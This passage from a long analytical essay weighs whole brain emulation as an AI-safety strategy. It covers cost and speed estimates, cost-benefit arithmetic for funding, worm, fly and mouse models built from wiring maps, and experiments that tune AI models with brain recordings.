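Binder rounds the fastest case down to six months and thinks more than a year is more realistic. Six months looks very fast, because scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 of the improved microscopes, and manufacturers worldwide now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. He leaves manufacturing out of the total because it could happen while researchers worked out the rules, but that would give a new industry only a few months to grow.

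### Running the finished emulation

Suppose somebody does build one. Binder measures its running cost in H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. He starts from 170 trillion synapses, each needing 80,000 operations a second:

170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

An H100 does about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the kind needed each second, so this would take about 200,000 chips, or several times more to allow for the time spent moving data in and out of memory. But most of the work is unnecessary, because the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, while a typical neuron in the cortex fires one to five times a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would do 10 to 50 times less work overall.

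Memory then becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 chips. Binder's range goes down to 10,000 because he considers deleting the weakest 50 to 90 per cent of synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that, so 40,000 is the better supported figure. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. About 12,000 of the newer 288-gigabyte chips mentioned earlier would be enough without deleting any synapses, though each costs more to rent.

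The speed limit weakens the emulation-first case more than the price does. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds. The arithmetic for the neurons takes 11 of them, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, a step could last only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough for the arithmetic alone. Adding chips would help for a while, but near 100 times human speed, a single message between chips would take up the whole step. Salamon and Bostrom both assumed much faster hardware. At five times human speed, Salamon's project with a four-year lead would gain about twenty years of subjective time instead of four thousand, and Bostrom's six-month lead would give two and a half years instead of fifty thousand.

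Binder's central figure for running an emulation is $40,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If emulations got 1 per cent of the AI computing power Binder expects the world to have at the end of 2026, about twenty could run at once.

These prices assume a detailed biological model. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities is nearly a thousand times lower than what Binder's model requires. If someone could compress an emulation's memory and arithmetic by that much, it would cost about $40 an hour to run, less than the professional. Binder thinks a compressed emulation might reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour but doubts it could do so for months or years. Compression would also weaken the case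 for trusting the emulation, since the compressed version would be an ordinary neural network trained to imitate an emulation.

He doubts that even an accurate emulation would be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into testing it. He also sees little need for an emulation as a working example of human values. Language models have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning a brain for emulation would kill the person. If brain research reveals something useful about how drives work, as Byrnes hopes, that will happen long before anyone completes an emulation.

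### What $100 million would buy

Binder thinks emulation could still matter if governments agreed to halt AI development once AGI had arrived, and the agreement lasted long enough for someone to build emulations. He uses this scenario to estimate the value of spending $100 million on emulation now.

He guesses that the money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, out of the twelve months it would take after AGI. That helps only if the moratorium collapses in the short gap between the earlier date and the later one. Let h be the chance of collapse each month, T the time needed to build an emulation and Δ the time saved. The chance that the money makes the difference is roughly

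h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. Since the timing is unlikely to be that convenient, he uses 0.3 per cent. He then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10 per cent chance that world politics would allow a moratorium if they were, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if they arrived in time:

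10% × 10% × 0.3% × 10 points = 0.0003 points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the benefit is 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars. Larger sums achieve less per dollar because the field is too small to use them well. At $1 billion, Binder's estimate drops to 0.05 basis points per billion.

The two 10 per cent guesses are the weakest inputs. Raising both to 30 per cent would multiply the answer by nine, and lowering both to 3 per cent would divide it by about eleven. The 0.3-month figure is hardly more certain, because it depends on how much of today's research would still be useful to an AGI that could redo most of it. The calculation also covers only a moratorium that begins after AGI. If governments stopped AI development earlier, researchers would have to build emulations without AGI's help, which could take decades.

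### How far AI has come without brain data

By December 2026, AI had advanced a long way without relying much on brain maps or brain recordings. Counting generously, Binder credits neuroscience with about 20 per cent of the major advances in the history of deep learning, but only about 5 per cent of those in the past 15 years and almost none in the last five. He thinks neuroscience contributed nothing to routine improvements, such as better training recipes and data selection. By his figures from April 2026, a leading language model could write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

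Brains still have some advantages over AI models. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Binder assumes that one running copy of a leading AI model takes 8 to 16 H100 chips, which together can draw 5,600 to 11,200 watts, although that copy can serve many users at once. People also learn language from far fewer words than a language model does. And a brain keeps changing as it works, while developers normally train a model and then hold its connections fixed while people use it. A model can keep notes and look things up later, but that isn't the same as learning a new skill.

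None of these gaps has stopped AI from advancing, and this is Binder's main reason for thinking that brain data adds little danger. He estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, based on the history of deep learning and on how little the world spends on relevant brain research compared with AI. He then estimates that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on that research. Multiplying the two gives the expected speed-up:

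3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

With his most pessimistic inputs, AGI would still arrive only about four days sooner. But the memo gives three different figures for annual spending on relevant neuroscience, from $0.5 billion to as much as $4 billion. Using the lowest figure would raise the central estimate to about two days.

The delay of about a day is small, but so is the benefit Binder calculates for the same money. If each year lost adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the figure used in the previous section, losing 0.8 days adds about 0.002 points. That is roughly seven times the 0.0003-point benefit. On Binder's numbers, a funder who thinks a lost year adds more than about 0.14 points should expect the project to do slightly more harm than good.

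The larger problem is that 0.8 days is an average. It treats an emulation project as typical neuroscience, but Benson-Tilsen argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that such a project has to look for the brain's algorithms. Binder does consider a sudden breakthrough. He supposes a 20 per cent chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery speeds up AI by five years, and calls this generous. That averages one year per decade, or 10 per cent of AI progress, and raises the estimate for $100 million to about two and a half days. The average is still small, but people fear the one-in-five case, in which the world would lose five years of preparation.

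His argument also applies only to the speed of AI progress. It doesn't cover models that predict how people respond, which might become more useful to an AI system as the system becomes more capable.

### Brain research during a pause

Brain data adds little if AI companies are racing ahead anyway, but it would matter more during a long pause. If governments limited large training runs for twenty years, starting in 2027, Schons's optimistic schedule would put a mouse emulation about halfway through the pause and a human emulation around the end. AI companies would have made much less progress on their own, so anything brain research revealed about learning would be a larger share of what people knew about building AGI.

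The spending comparison behind Binder's estimate shows how large the change could be. He puts AI research at $100 billion to $200 billion a year and relevant neuroscience at $2 billion to $4 billion, so neuroscience is about 2 per cent of the two combined. If a pause cut AI research to $5 billion (an invented figure) and left neuroscience at $3 billion, neuroscience's share would rise to about 38 per cent. Spending is a crude measure of influence, but an estimate made during a race clearly can't be applied to a pause.

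If a pause controlled chips, inspectors would detect a human emulation fairly easily, because it would need 10,000 or more chips in one place, and that many are hard to hide. But Benson-Tilsen expects a ban to miss small-scale ideas, and a learning rule taken from the cortex would be one of them. If the rule let AI systems learn from far fewer examples, it might also reduce the computing power needed for AGI to a level that inspectors would miss. Nobody knows whether the brain contains such a rule in a form that computers could use, but brains still seem to learn more efficiently than AI systems do.

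Long pauses may be unlikely. If there were a 10 per cent chance of one (Binder's figure for a moratorium in a world where emulations are useful), and a one in five chance (an invented figure) that brain research would end it early, the chance of losing a pause this way would be only 2 per cent, and a single $100 million project would account for only part of that. But ending a pause early could remove a decade or more of delay, far more than Binder's average suggests. The emulation-first plan also depends on a pause, since without one there is no time to build emulations. Anyone who funds emulation for use during a pause therefore has to consider whether the research would help to end it.

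### What the brain would have to offer

The other reply is Benson-Tilsen's argument, described earlier, that an emulation could be decisive only if brains can do something important that AI can't. Binder's position is consistent with this argument because he expects AI to outclass emulations at almost everything. But supporters then have no strong reason to build an emulation unless he is wrong about AI, in which case Benson-Tilsen's worry about what other developers would take from the project applies again.

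Supporters who want emulations for their human values, not for superior intelligence, can escape this dilemma. But they would still have to work out the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Binder considers a serious programme to find these rules the most valuable preparation anyone could fund before AGI, but also the least likely to succeed, and he notes that almost nobody is working on it. This research is also the most likely to show AI developers how a brain learns from so few examples and keeps learning throughout life.

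## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Supporters and critics of emulation disagree about whether researchers could copy a brain by measuring its parts and joining them up in software, without learning how it thinks. Experiments could largely settle this. If researchers can copy a brain this way, an emulation could arrive before AI developers have any new principles to borrow. If they first have to work out what the parts do and why, brain-inspired AI will probably arrive before emulation.

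Hanson, the economist who predicted an economy of cheap emulations, thinks measuring the parts is enough to copy a brain. In his book *The Age of Em*, he argues that brains evolved to process signals, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else inside it. Engineers have already built artificial ears and eyes that rely on this separation. He expects that once engineers can emulate the signals of every cell, they will be able to emulate the whole brain.

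Byrnes disagrees in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He compares the computer code an emulation would have under each view. Hanson's emulation would be an enormous list of neurons, their properties and their connections, which nobody could read as a description of thinking. Byrnes expects something more like the code of an AI system, with readable learning algorithms and a large unreadable database of what the person had learned.

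He would prefer Hanson to be right. A copy of a kind and clever person that nobody understands could do safety research but would be hard to turn into anything else, because most changes would break it. If people could understand the code, someone could make the cortex ten times larger and replace the person's drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

### The worm

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, but no model reproduces everything the worm does. One of the most detailed attempts is BAAIWorm, published in 2024 by a team led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, dividing each into many compartments, and connects them to a simulated body with muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do.

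The wiring diagram showed which neurons to connect, but not how strongly. The team trained the connection strengths until the model's neurons were active together in roughly the same patterns as in recordings of real worms. So even for the best-mapped animal, the modellers had to fit much of the model to recorded activity, and the model produced one realistic behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues scored simulations of several species on ten features and found none that did well on all ten.

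### Flies built from wiring diagrams

In 2024, groups led by Philip Shiu, Janne Lappalainen and Benjamin Cowley each published a fly model in *Nature*. The models draw on biology to very different degrees. Cowley's is the courtship model described earlier.

| Model | Taken from biology | Trained or tuned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | wiring of the whole brain, predicted transmitters, standard values for neurons | one number, the strength of a synapse | predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions |
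| Lappalainen and colleagues | wiring of 64 cell types that process visual motion | unknown properties of the neurons and synapses, by training on a motion-detection task | matched recordings from dozens of experiments |
| Cowley and colleagues | behaviour of flies with one type of visual neuron silenced | the connections of an artificial network | predicted courtship behaviour, and neural activity only modestly |

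Shiu and colleagues' model comes closest to Hanson's idea. It uses a very simple neuron, whose voltage v drifts back towards a resting level v₀ while a combined input g pushes it up or down:

τ × dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here τ is a constant that sets how quickly the voltage drifts. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike that arrives from another neuron changes g by

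s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two cells, and s is +1 if the sending cell excites its target and −1 if it inhibits it. The map supplies n, and software predicts s from the appearance of the synapses. Shiu and colleagues chose the 0.275 so that sugar would activate a neuron involved in feeding, and the model still worked when they changed this number by 30 per cent.

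In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. The company's chief executive announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and uses them to select actions such as walking or grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The company chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body.

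*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed criticism of the announcement, points out that a short script could have replaced the brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The video would have looked much the same. The model also leaves out about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, which turn the brain's commands into leg movements. This omission is serious because the latest map of the fly's whole nervous system suggests that local circuits handle much of the body's control, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

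Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and trained the link between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga of Janelia Research Campus thought any random network might have made Eon's fly walk. Shiu agreed that Eon's model wasn't a full copy of a fly. The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's wiring as a controller's architecture and trains the controller to move a body.

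Cowley suggested testing whether a randomly connected brain could do the same things. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu's values and no training. For the control, they shuffled the connections so that each neuron had the same number as before but different partners.

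The team first tested 15 pathways whose roles were already known from experiments, after writing down what would count as success. Seven met the criteria and stopped working when the wiring was shuffled. Four failed, and the other four worked only in part or with help. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the team added a connection by hand. In a real fly, the two cells are linked by an electrical synapse, a type of connection the map doesn't record.

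They then put the model in a body and had 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources with the measured wiring and 18 per cent with the shuffled wiring. This is good evidence that the wiring contributes something, but it contributes less than one might infer from those figures, because a hand-written rule worked out which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The brain model mainly supplied how attractive the odour was.

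In another experiment, set in a simpler arena, the team deleted the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about odours, and the flies found none of the three sources. When the team replaced the mushroom body's output with a constant number, the flies found all three.

### The mouse

Nobody has a comparable model of a mouse. The best data come from MICrONS, the project that produced the cubic-millimetre map of visual cortex mentioned earlier. The dataset is unusual because it includes both the activity and the wiring of the same cells. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the tissue while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

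In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model in *Nature* that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films. It predicted responses to new videos, and to kinds of patterns, such as moving dots, that weren't in its training data. It needed only a little extra data to work for a new mouse.

Wang and colleagues trained their model, an artificial network, to give the right responses rather than building it from the wiring, which makes it a simulation. But when they applied it to the MICrONS mouse, what the model had learned about a neuron's responses helped them predict the neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections. So what a neuron does is statistically linked to how it looks, although emulating a mammal would require predicting in the opposite direction, from how a neuron looks to what it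 does.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed taking this approach much further by recording a mouse's brain and behaviour in great detail, then training a network in a simulated body until it acted like the mouse. This wouldn't require much understanding of how the brain works, but a system trained to act like its original may not share the original's values, as Benson-Tilsen argues about gap-filling.

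### What is lost when connections stay fixed

In the equation for Shiu's simulated fly, n is the number of synapses the real fly had when it died, and this number stays the same throughout the simulation. Most of the other models are also fixed once training ends.

Modellers hold the connections fixed mainly because they don't know the rules by which connections change, and those rules can't be read from a map. Researchers have to observe the same cells before and after an experience to find them, and large recordings usually last minutes or hours. In every species Zanichelli and colleagues covered, the recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. Errors in a learning rule can also accumulate, since each wrong change becomes the starting point for the next.

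A fixed model can still produce reflexes and other quick responses. But a fly whose brain could not change over minutes would go straight back to an odour that had just been paired with a shock.

Changes over hours are harder to study. An animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or several days later. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that found a likely mechanism in the cortex. Two molecular processes start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one ends after about three hours and the other after eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds might find that the data made no sense.

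Byrnes suspects that similar processes help with ordinary thinking. He finds it easier to use an idea he thought about three hours ago than one he last thought about yesterday, and an emulated scientist might need the same ability. Connections between neurons also grow and disappear over days, and lasting memories probably depend on these changes.

Minnick and colleagues added one kind of plasticity to their simulated fly. In real flies, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when an odour comes with something unpleasant. The team wrote this rule into the model and supplied the dopamine signal themselves. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did.

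However, simulated flies that received the signal without the odour avoided the odour just as much, so they hadn't learned to associate the two. About two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells, the odour cells of the mushroom body, fired even without an odour, whereas in a living fly 5 to 10 per cent respond to any particular odour. The team traced most of the problem to one class of synapse elsewhere in the odour pathway and reduced its strength to 15 per cent. After that, the simulated flies learned only when the odour and the signal came together.

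### The argument that copying needs understanding

One of Byrnes's eight examples is the reflex that releases milk during suckling. Every few minutes, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst. The bursts are easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model that produces them from the properties of individual cells. They knew exactly what the model had to do, and these neurons are unusually easy to study. The cells were hard to model because they coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. They do this without synapses or electrical junctions between them, so a wiring map would not show it.

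Byrnes also questions the assumption that a brain has only a few kinds of parts, arranged into many different circuits. If that were true, measuring the parts would be much less work than understanding the circuits. He argues that there can't be more than a few thousand distinct circuits, because about 20,000 genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body, and he thinks there might be about as many kinds of parts. For example, some synapses in the thalamus connect three neurons instead of two, and some receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time.

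These examples show that copying a brain is very hard, but not that it requires a theory of how the brain thinks. With enough measurements, researchers might have discovered how oxytocin neurons communicate without knowing that the bursts release milk. The need to check their work is a better reason to expect that researchers would have to understand the brain.

Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, used to emphasise that researchers only needed to know the brain's basic mechanisms to emulate it. In a later podcast interview, he called this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that they have collected the right data and put it into the right model. They have to test both assumptions. To tell whether a model of a human hippocampus works, he said, they need a fairly good understanding of how the real one works. He still thinks they could copy a particular person without understanding everything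 about that person.

The simulated fly built by Minnick and colleagues supports Koene's view. The team could recognise the fault in its mushroom body because other researchers had measured how many Kenyon cells respond in living flies. They might have missed a similar fault in a little-studied part of a human brain. But a modeller can aim for the measured figure of 5 to 10 per cent without a theory of smell. People building emulations may need to know a great deal about what normal brain activity looks like and much less about why it works, in which case their research would give AI developers less to use.

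Byrnes has another reason to expect brain-inspired AI before emulation, and it holds even if emulation doesn't require a theory of the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that copying the brain's main algorithms is much easier than explaining everything its cells do. He doubts that scientists will manage the full explanation in the foreseeable future, even for the simplest worm. Someone else could therefore work out the algorithms while emulation researchers were still measuring receptors.

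### Simulating a computer chip

People can run a program without knowing how it works because engineers fully understand the computer's processor. Nobody understands neurons that well. Byrnes adds that copying at too low a level can also be far too slow. He says the fastest modern computer couldn't run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating individual transistors. In his view, a practical copy has to reproduce the logic instead, which requires understanding it.

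In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on an old microprocessor, the 6502, while it ran three video games. In one experiment they disabled its transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain. Of 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were essential to all three games, 200 to two of them and 186 to only one, according to Communications of the ACM, but these results did not explain how the chip ran a game.

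Jonas and Kording's study is usually read as a warning that more data won't necessarily bring understanding, but it is quite encouraging for emulation. The chip they studied was a simulation that other engineers had reconstructed from images of the real chip, and it ran the games correctly. Those engineers knew how a transistor works and how the transistors were connected, so they could copy the chip without first explaining what each part was for.

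Neurons are much harder to work with than transistors. Lobsters and other crustaceans have a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements. Researchers have its wiring diagram and have spent decades recording and modelling it, but they still can't fully explain how it works. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience, *The Idea of the Brain*, which notes that the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and that a neuron's composition changes over time.

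An emulation might not need every neuron to be exactly right. In the discussion of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader noted that artificial networks often keep working after developers remove connections or round off their weights, and expected individual neurons to matter less in larger brains. Another replied that small random errors may cancel out, but an error that affects every neuron in the same way may not. Their example was LSD, a tiny amount of which can change a person's whole state of mind. The first reader answered that LSD's effects are already visible in a small group of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch an error like that early.

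The simulated fly partly fits both readers' arguments. After Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20 per cent of its neurons, it still found, on average, more than two of the arena's three odour sources. When they removed the 1 per cent with the most synapses, it found none and could barely move its legs. Giving a single class of synapse the wrong strength was enough to spoil its learning.

### Inferring function from structure

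Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to start with small animals might avoid the need for a theory. Researchers would record and map each animal's brain, and also stimulate chosen cells to see which others respond. With enough of this data, they could train a model to predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from how it looks, then apply the model to maps of mammal brains.

If this worked, it would come close to copying without understanding. The model would predict how a synapse behaves from how it looks, and the people building the emulation wouldn't need to know why the synapse behaved that way or what the circuit was for.

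The best evidence for the plan in mammals is the link between a synapse's size and its strength, which Simone Holler and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then measured the synapses between the same cells with an electron microscope. Strength increased roughly linearly with size, so a modeller could estimate a connection's strength from an image. Shiu's fly model instead treats every synapse as equal.

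The study covered only one kind of connection, between excitatory neurons in one area of cortex. It also found that a synapse has, on average, at least 2.7 sites where it can release transmitter, so these synapses are more complicated than many models assume. And a synapse's size doesn't show how it will change, which was Benson-Tilsen's objection.

More molecular detail might reveal some of the rules for how a brain changes. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses labelling many kinds of receptor at once, either with combinations of fluorescent tags or by washing out one set of tags and adding another. It suggests that the plan is most likely to fail because researchers can't label enough proteins.

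If researchers record a small animal's neurons for only an hour or two before mapping its brain, a model trained on the results can learn how neurons respond but very little about how they change over days. Researchers would need other experiments to learn the rules governing those changes. They would also have to show that what they had learned from flies and fish applied to mammals.

### A test with trained flies

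A fruit fly emulation could answer much of the question. Researchers would train some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a different one, then map their brains. They would give the maps to modellers who didn't know how each fly had been trained. The modellers would be allowed to use general measurements of fly neurons, but not to adjust the model until it behaved as they wanted.

Each emulation should avoid the odour that its own fly had learned to avoid. It should then learn to avoid a new odour about as quickly as living flies do, and remember it for about as long. Shuffled versions of the same brains should fail. A model that passed would have copied an individual's memory as well as a general ability to learn, and a set of ready-made controllers couldn't pass.

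Existing maps may not be good enough to read memories from. In flies, learning weakens the output synapses of Kenyon cells. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, the software found about 37 of these synapses per cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. The physical trace of a memory might also be too subtle to see in the images.

The modellers would also need to record every correction they made and why. If the emulation passed using only measurements of its parts, Hanson would be right about flies. If it passed only after the modellers had worked out what particular circuits were for and repaired them, the result would favour Byrnes. Carboncopies responded to Eon's announcement by asking the field to agree on what counts as success for an emulation, and that agreement could include rules about corrections. Success in flies would still leave the question open for humans, because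 researchers can record and stimulate a fly's neurons in ways they can't in a person.

Even if researchers emulated a brain without understanding it, AI developers could still copy its learning rules without a theory of how they work, as Benson-Tilsen argues. Hanson's list of billions of neurons might be unreadable, but the program would still need explicit rules for how each type of synapse changes, and those rules would be a small, separate part of the code.

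## Whether brain data has improved AI systems

The danger of emulation research depends partly on whether AI developers can use its findings. Some well-known ideas in AI came from neuroscience, or at least resemble something in the brain. More recently, researchers have trained AI models on recordings of brain activity to test directly whether the data improves the models' performance on any task.

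### Ideas AI took from the brain

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, are the clearest example of AI that drew on brain data. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to a line at a particular angle in one place, and others responded to the same line anywhere within a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers loosely modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. They used backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. This method did not come from brain data, and neuroscientists still disagree over whether brains do anything like it.

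Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology, and particularly to experiments on how animals learn from rewards. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method in which a program learns from its own surprise:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the program predicted from its situation, r is the reward it then received, and V(s′) is the reward it predicts from its new situation. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons behave much like δ, firing more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. But in this case neuroscientists used an idea from AI to explain the brain.

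Replay is harder to classify. When rats rest, their brains repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari games partly by training again on stored records of earlier play, and mentioned the biological parallel. However, Long-Ji Lin had used the same method in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

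Neuroscience has therefore contributed loosely to AI, and probably less over time, as Binder also estimated. None of the three ideas required a large brain dataset. That is somewhat reassuring for people worried about large datasets, but it also means that one well-chosen finding can matter more than a huge collection of scans.

### Speech models trained on brain scans

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tested whether brain scans could help AI models understand speech. They took three existing models and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a small dataset. The dataset came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. For each stretch of audio, a model had to predict the brain's response in tens of thousands of voxels. If yᵥ is the measured response in voxel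 v and ŷᵥ is the prediction, the training reduced the total error

Σᵥ (yᵥ − ŷᵥ)²

The team hoped that learning to predict the brain's response to a story would also make a model better at representing the story's meaning. They tested the three models on six tasks, including speech recognition and identifying individual speech sounds. All three improved on five tasks. On the sixth, recognising a speaker's emotion, one improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

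The study is more convincing than most because the team also trained versions of the models on substitutes for the scans:

| What the model trained on | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|
| Scans in the wrong order | generally worse than the original model |
| The same audio, without scans | about the same as the original |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | as good as the original or better, but usually worse than with real scans |
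| Internal activity of text models (GPT-2 and Llama 2) | better on two tasks, the same two on which real scans helped most |

The scans therefore contributed something that a few more hours of audio didn't. They were a small addition to the training data, since two of the models had originally trained on about 960 hours of speech.

The tests were narrower than they sound, though. For every task except speech recognition, the team attached a simple classifier to each layer of the model and averaged the scores. A model's average can rise because its weaker layers improve, even if its best layer does not. Some of the most striking gains were for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The team used only its first half, which often scored close to chance before the extra training and so had a lot of room to improve.

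A developer would want to know whether brain scans improve a model more than data that is easier to get. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, came closest to testing this. ("Brain alignment" here means how well a model's internal activity predicts the brain's, and has nothing to do with an AI system's aims.) They trained a single model on scans of three people, each listening to about 16 hours of stories. They then compared it with a model tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, on the two tasks that had benefited most in the earlier study. As they added brain data, the brain-tuned model's performance rose until it matched the other model's, but did not exceed it. Running Llama 2 over a transcript costs almost nothing, while collecting 16 hours of scans requires an expensive machine and many hours of a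 volunteer's time.

Brain data has a clearer advantage when the goal is to predict brain activity. Moussa and Toneva's model needed a fifth as much data from a new person to do as well as the original, and its predictions eventually improved by up to 50 per cent. Training on Llama 2's activity didn't produce the same steady improvement. In another study, *BrainWavLM* (2025), a text model did provide much of the benefit. Fine-tuning on its activity improved predictions by 11.1 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for fine-tuning on brain scans.

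### Text models

The results for text models are weaker. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) studied BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, all very small by current standards. They used fMRI scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme. They trained one version of each model to keep predicting text while getting worse at predicting the readers' brain activity. They trained a control version the same way but with the scans in the wrong order, and a third version to predict brain activity better. They then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets.

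Overall, the versions that had lost the ability to predict brain activity did worse than the controls, although the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva conclude that resemblance to the brain is important for linguistic ability. But these versions may have done worse simply because they had lost information about meaning. Someone's brain activity while reading a sentence depends on what the sentence means, so a model that loses information about the activity will probably lose information about the meaning too.

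The versions trained to better predict brain activity outperformed the controls in every setting. But the controls were trained with a method designed to remove information, although the scrambled scans made it less effective. The original models are a fairer comparison, and the brain-trained versions did better than them in most settings but worse in some. The main results are also counts of how often one version beat another by a statistically significant margin, so they don't show how large the improvements were.

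*Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG* (Short, Basart and Erisken, 2026) describes using brain recordings to adjust a three-billion-parameter Llama model without further training. Llama is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each word influences the processing of the others. The team adjusted these attention weights in the model's early layers, using the strength of certain EEG rhythms recorded while people read the same text. The model's scores on reading comprehension tasks rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and shuffled or misaligned EEG didn't produce the same gains.

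On a test of 1,000 questions, this would mean 4 to 14 more correct answers. The method also needs someone to read the text first while wearing electrodes, and a developer could simply ask that person the question. The method is not a very practical way to improve AI, although the result suggests that EEG contains some information about which words matter.

Controls like Short and colleagues' are essential because language models can produce plausible answers without using the brain data. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to use fMRI data to reconstruct the language a person had heard. It largely bypassed the scans and relied on its ability to predict text. Without a blind control, in which the model gets no useful brain signal, a researcher could mistake fluent guesses for language decoded from the brain.

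### Image models

Researchers have tried for longer to improve image recognition with brain data. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026), which extends the idea to arm movements, cites a 2018 study that used fMRI data to decide which training errors should count most. Much of the later work was about robustness, or whether a network still recognises an image after someone has added noise to it or altered it to fool the network.

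In studies collected by Mineault and colleagues, responses from about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex improved a network's accuracy on noisy images by 22.5 per cent, and responses from only 188 monkey neurons improved accuracy under deliberate attacks by about 10 to 21 per cent. But most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no special protection, even though engineers already had a good defence in adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images.

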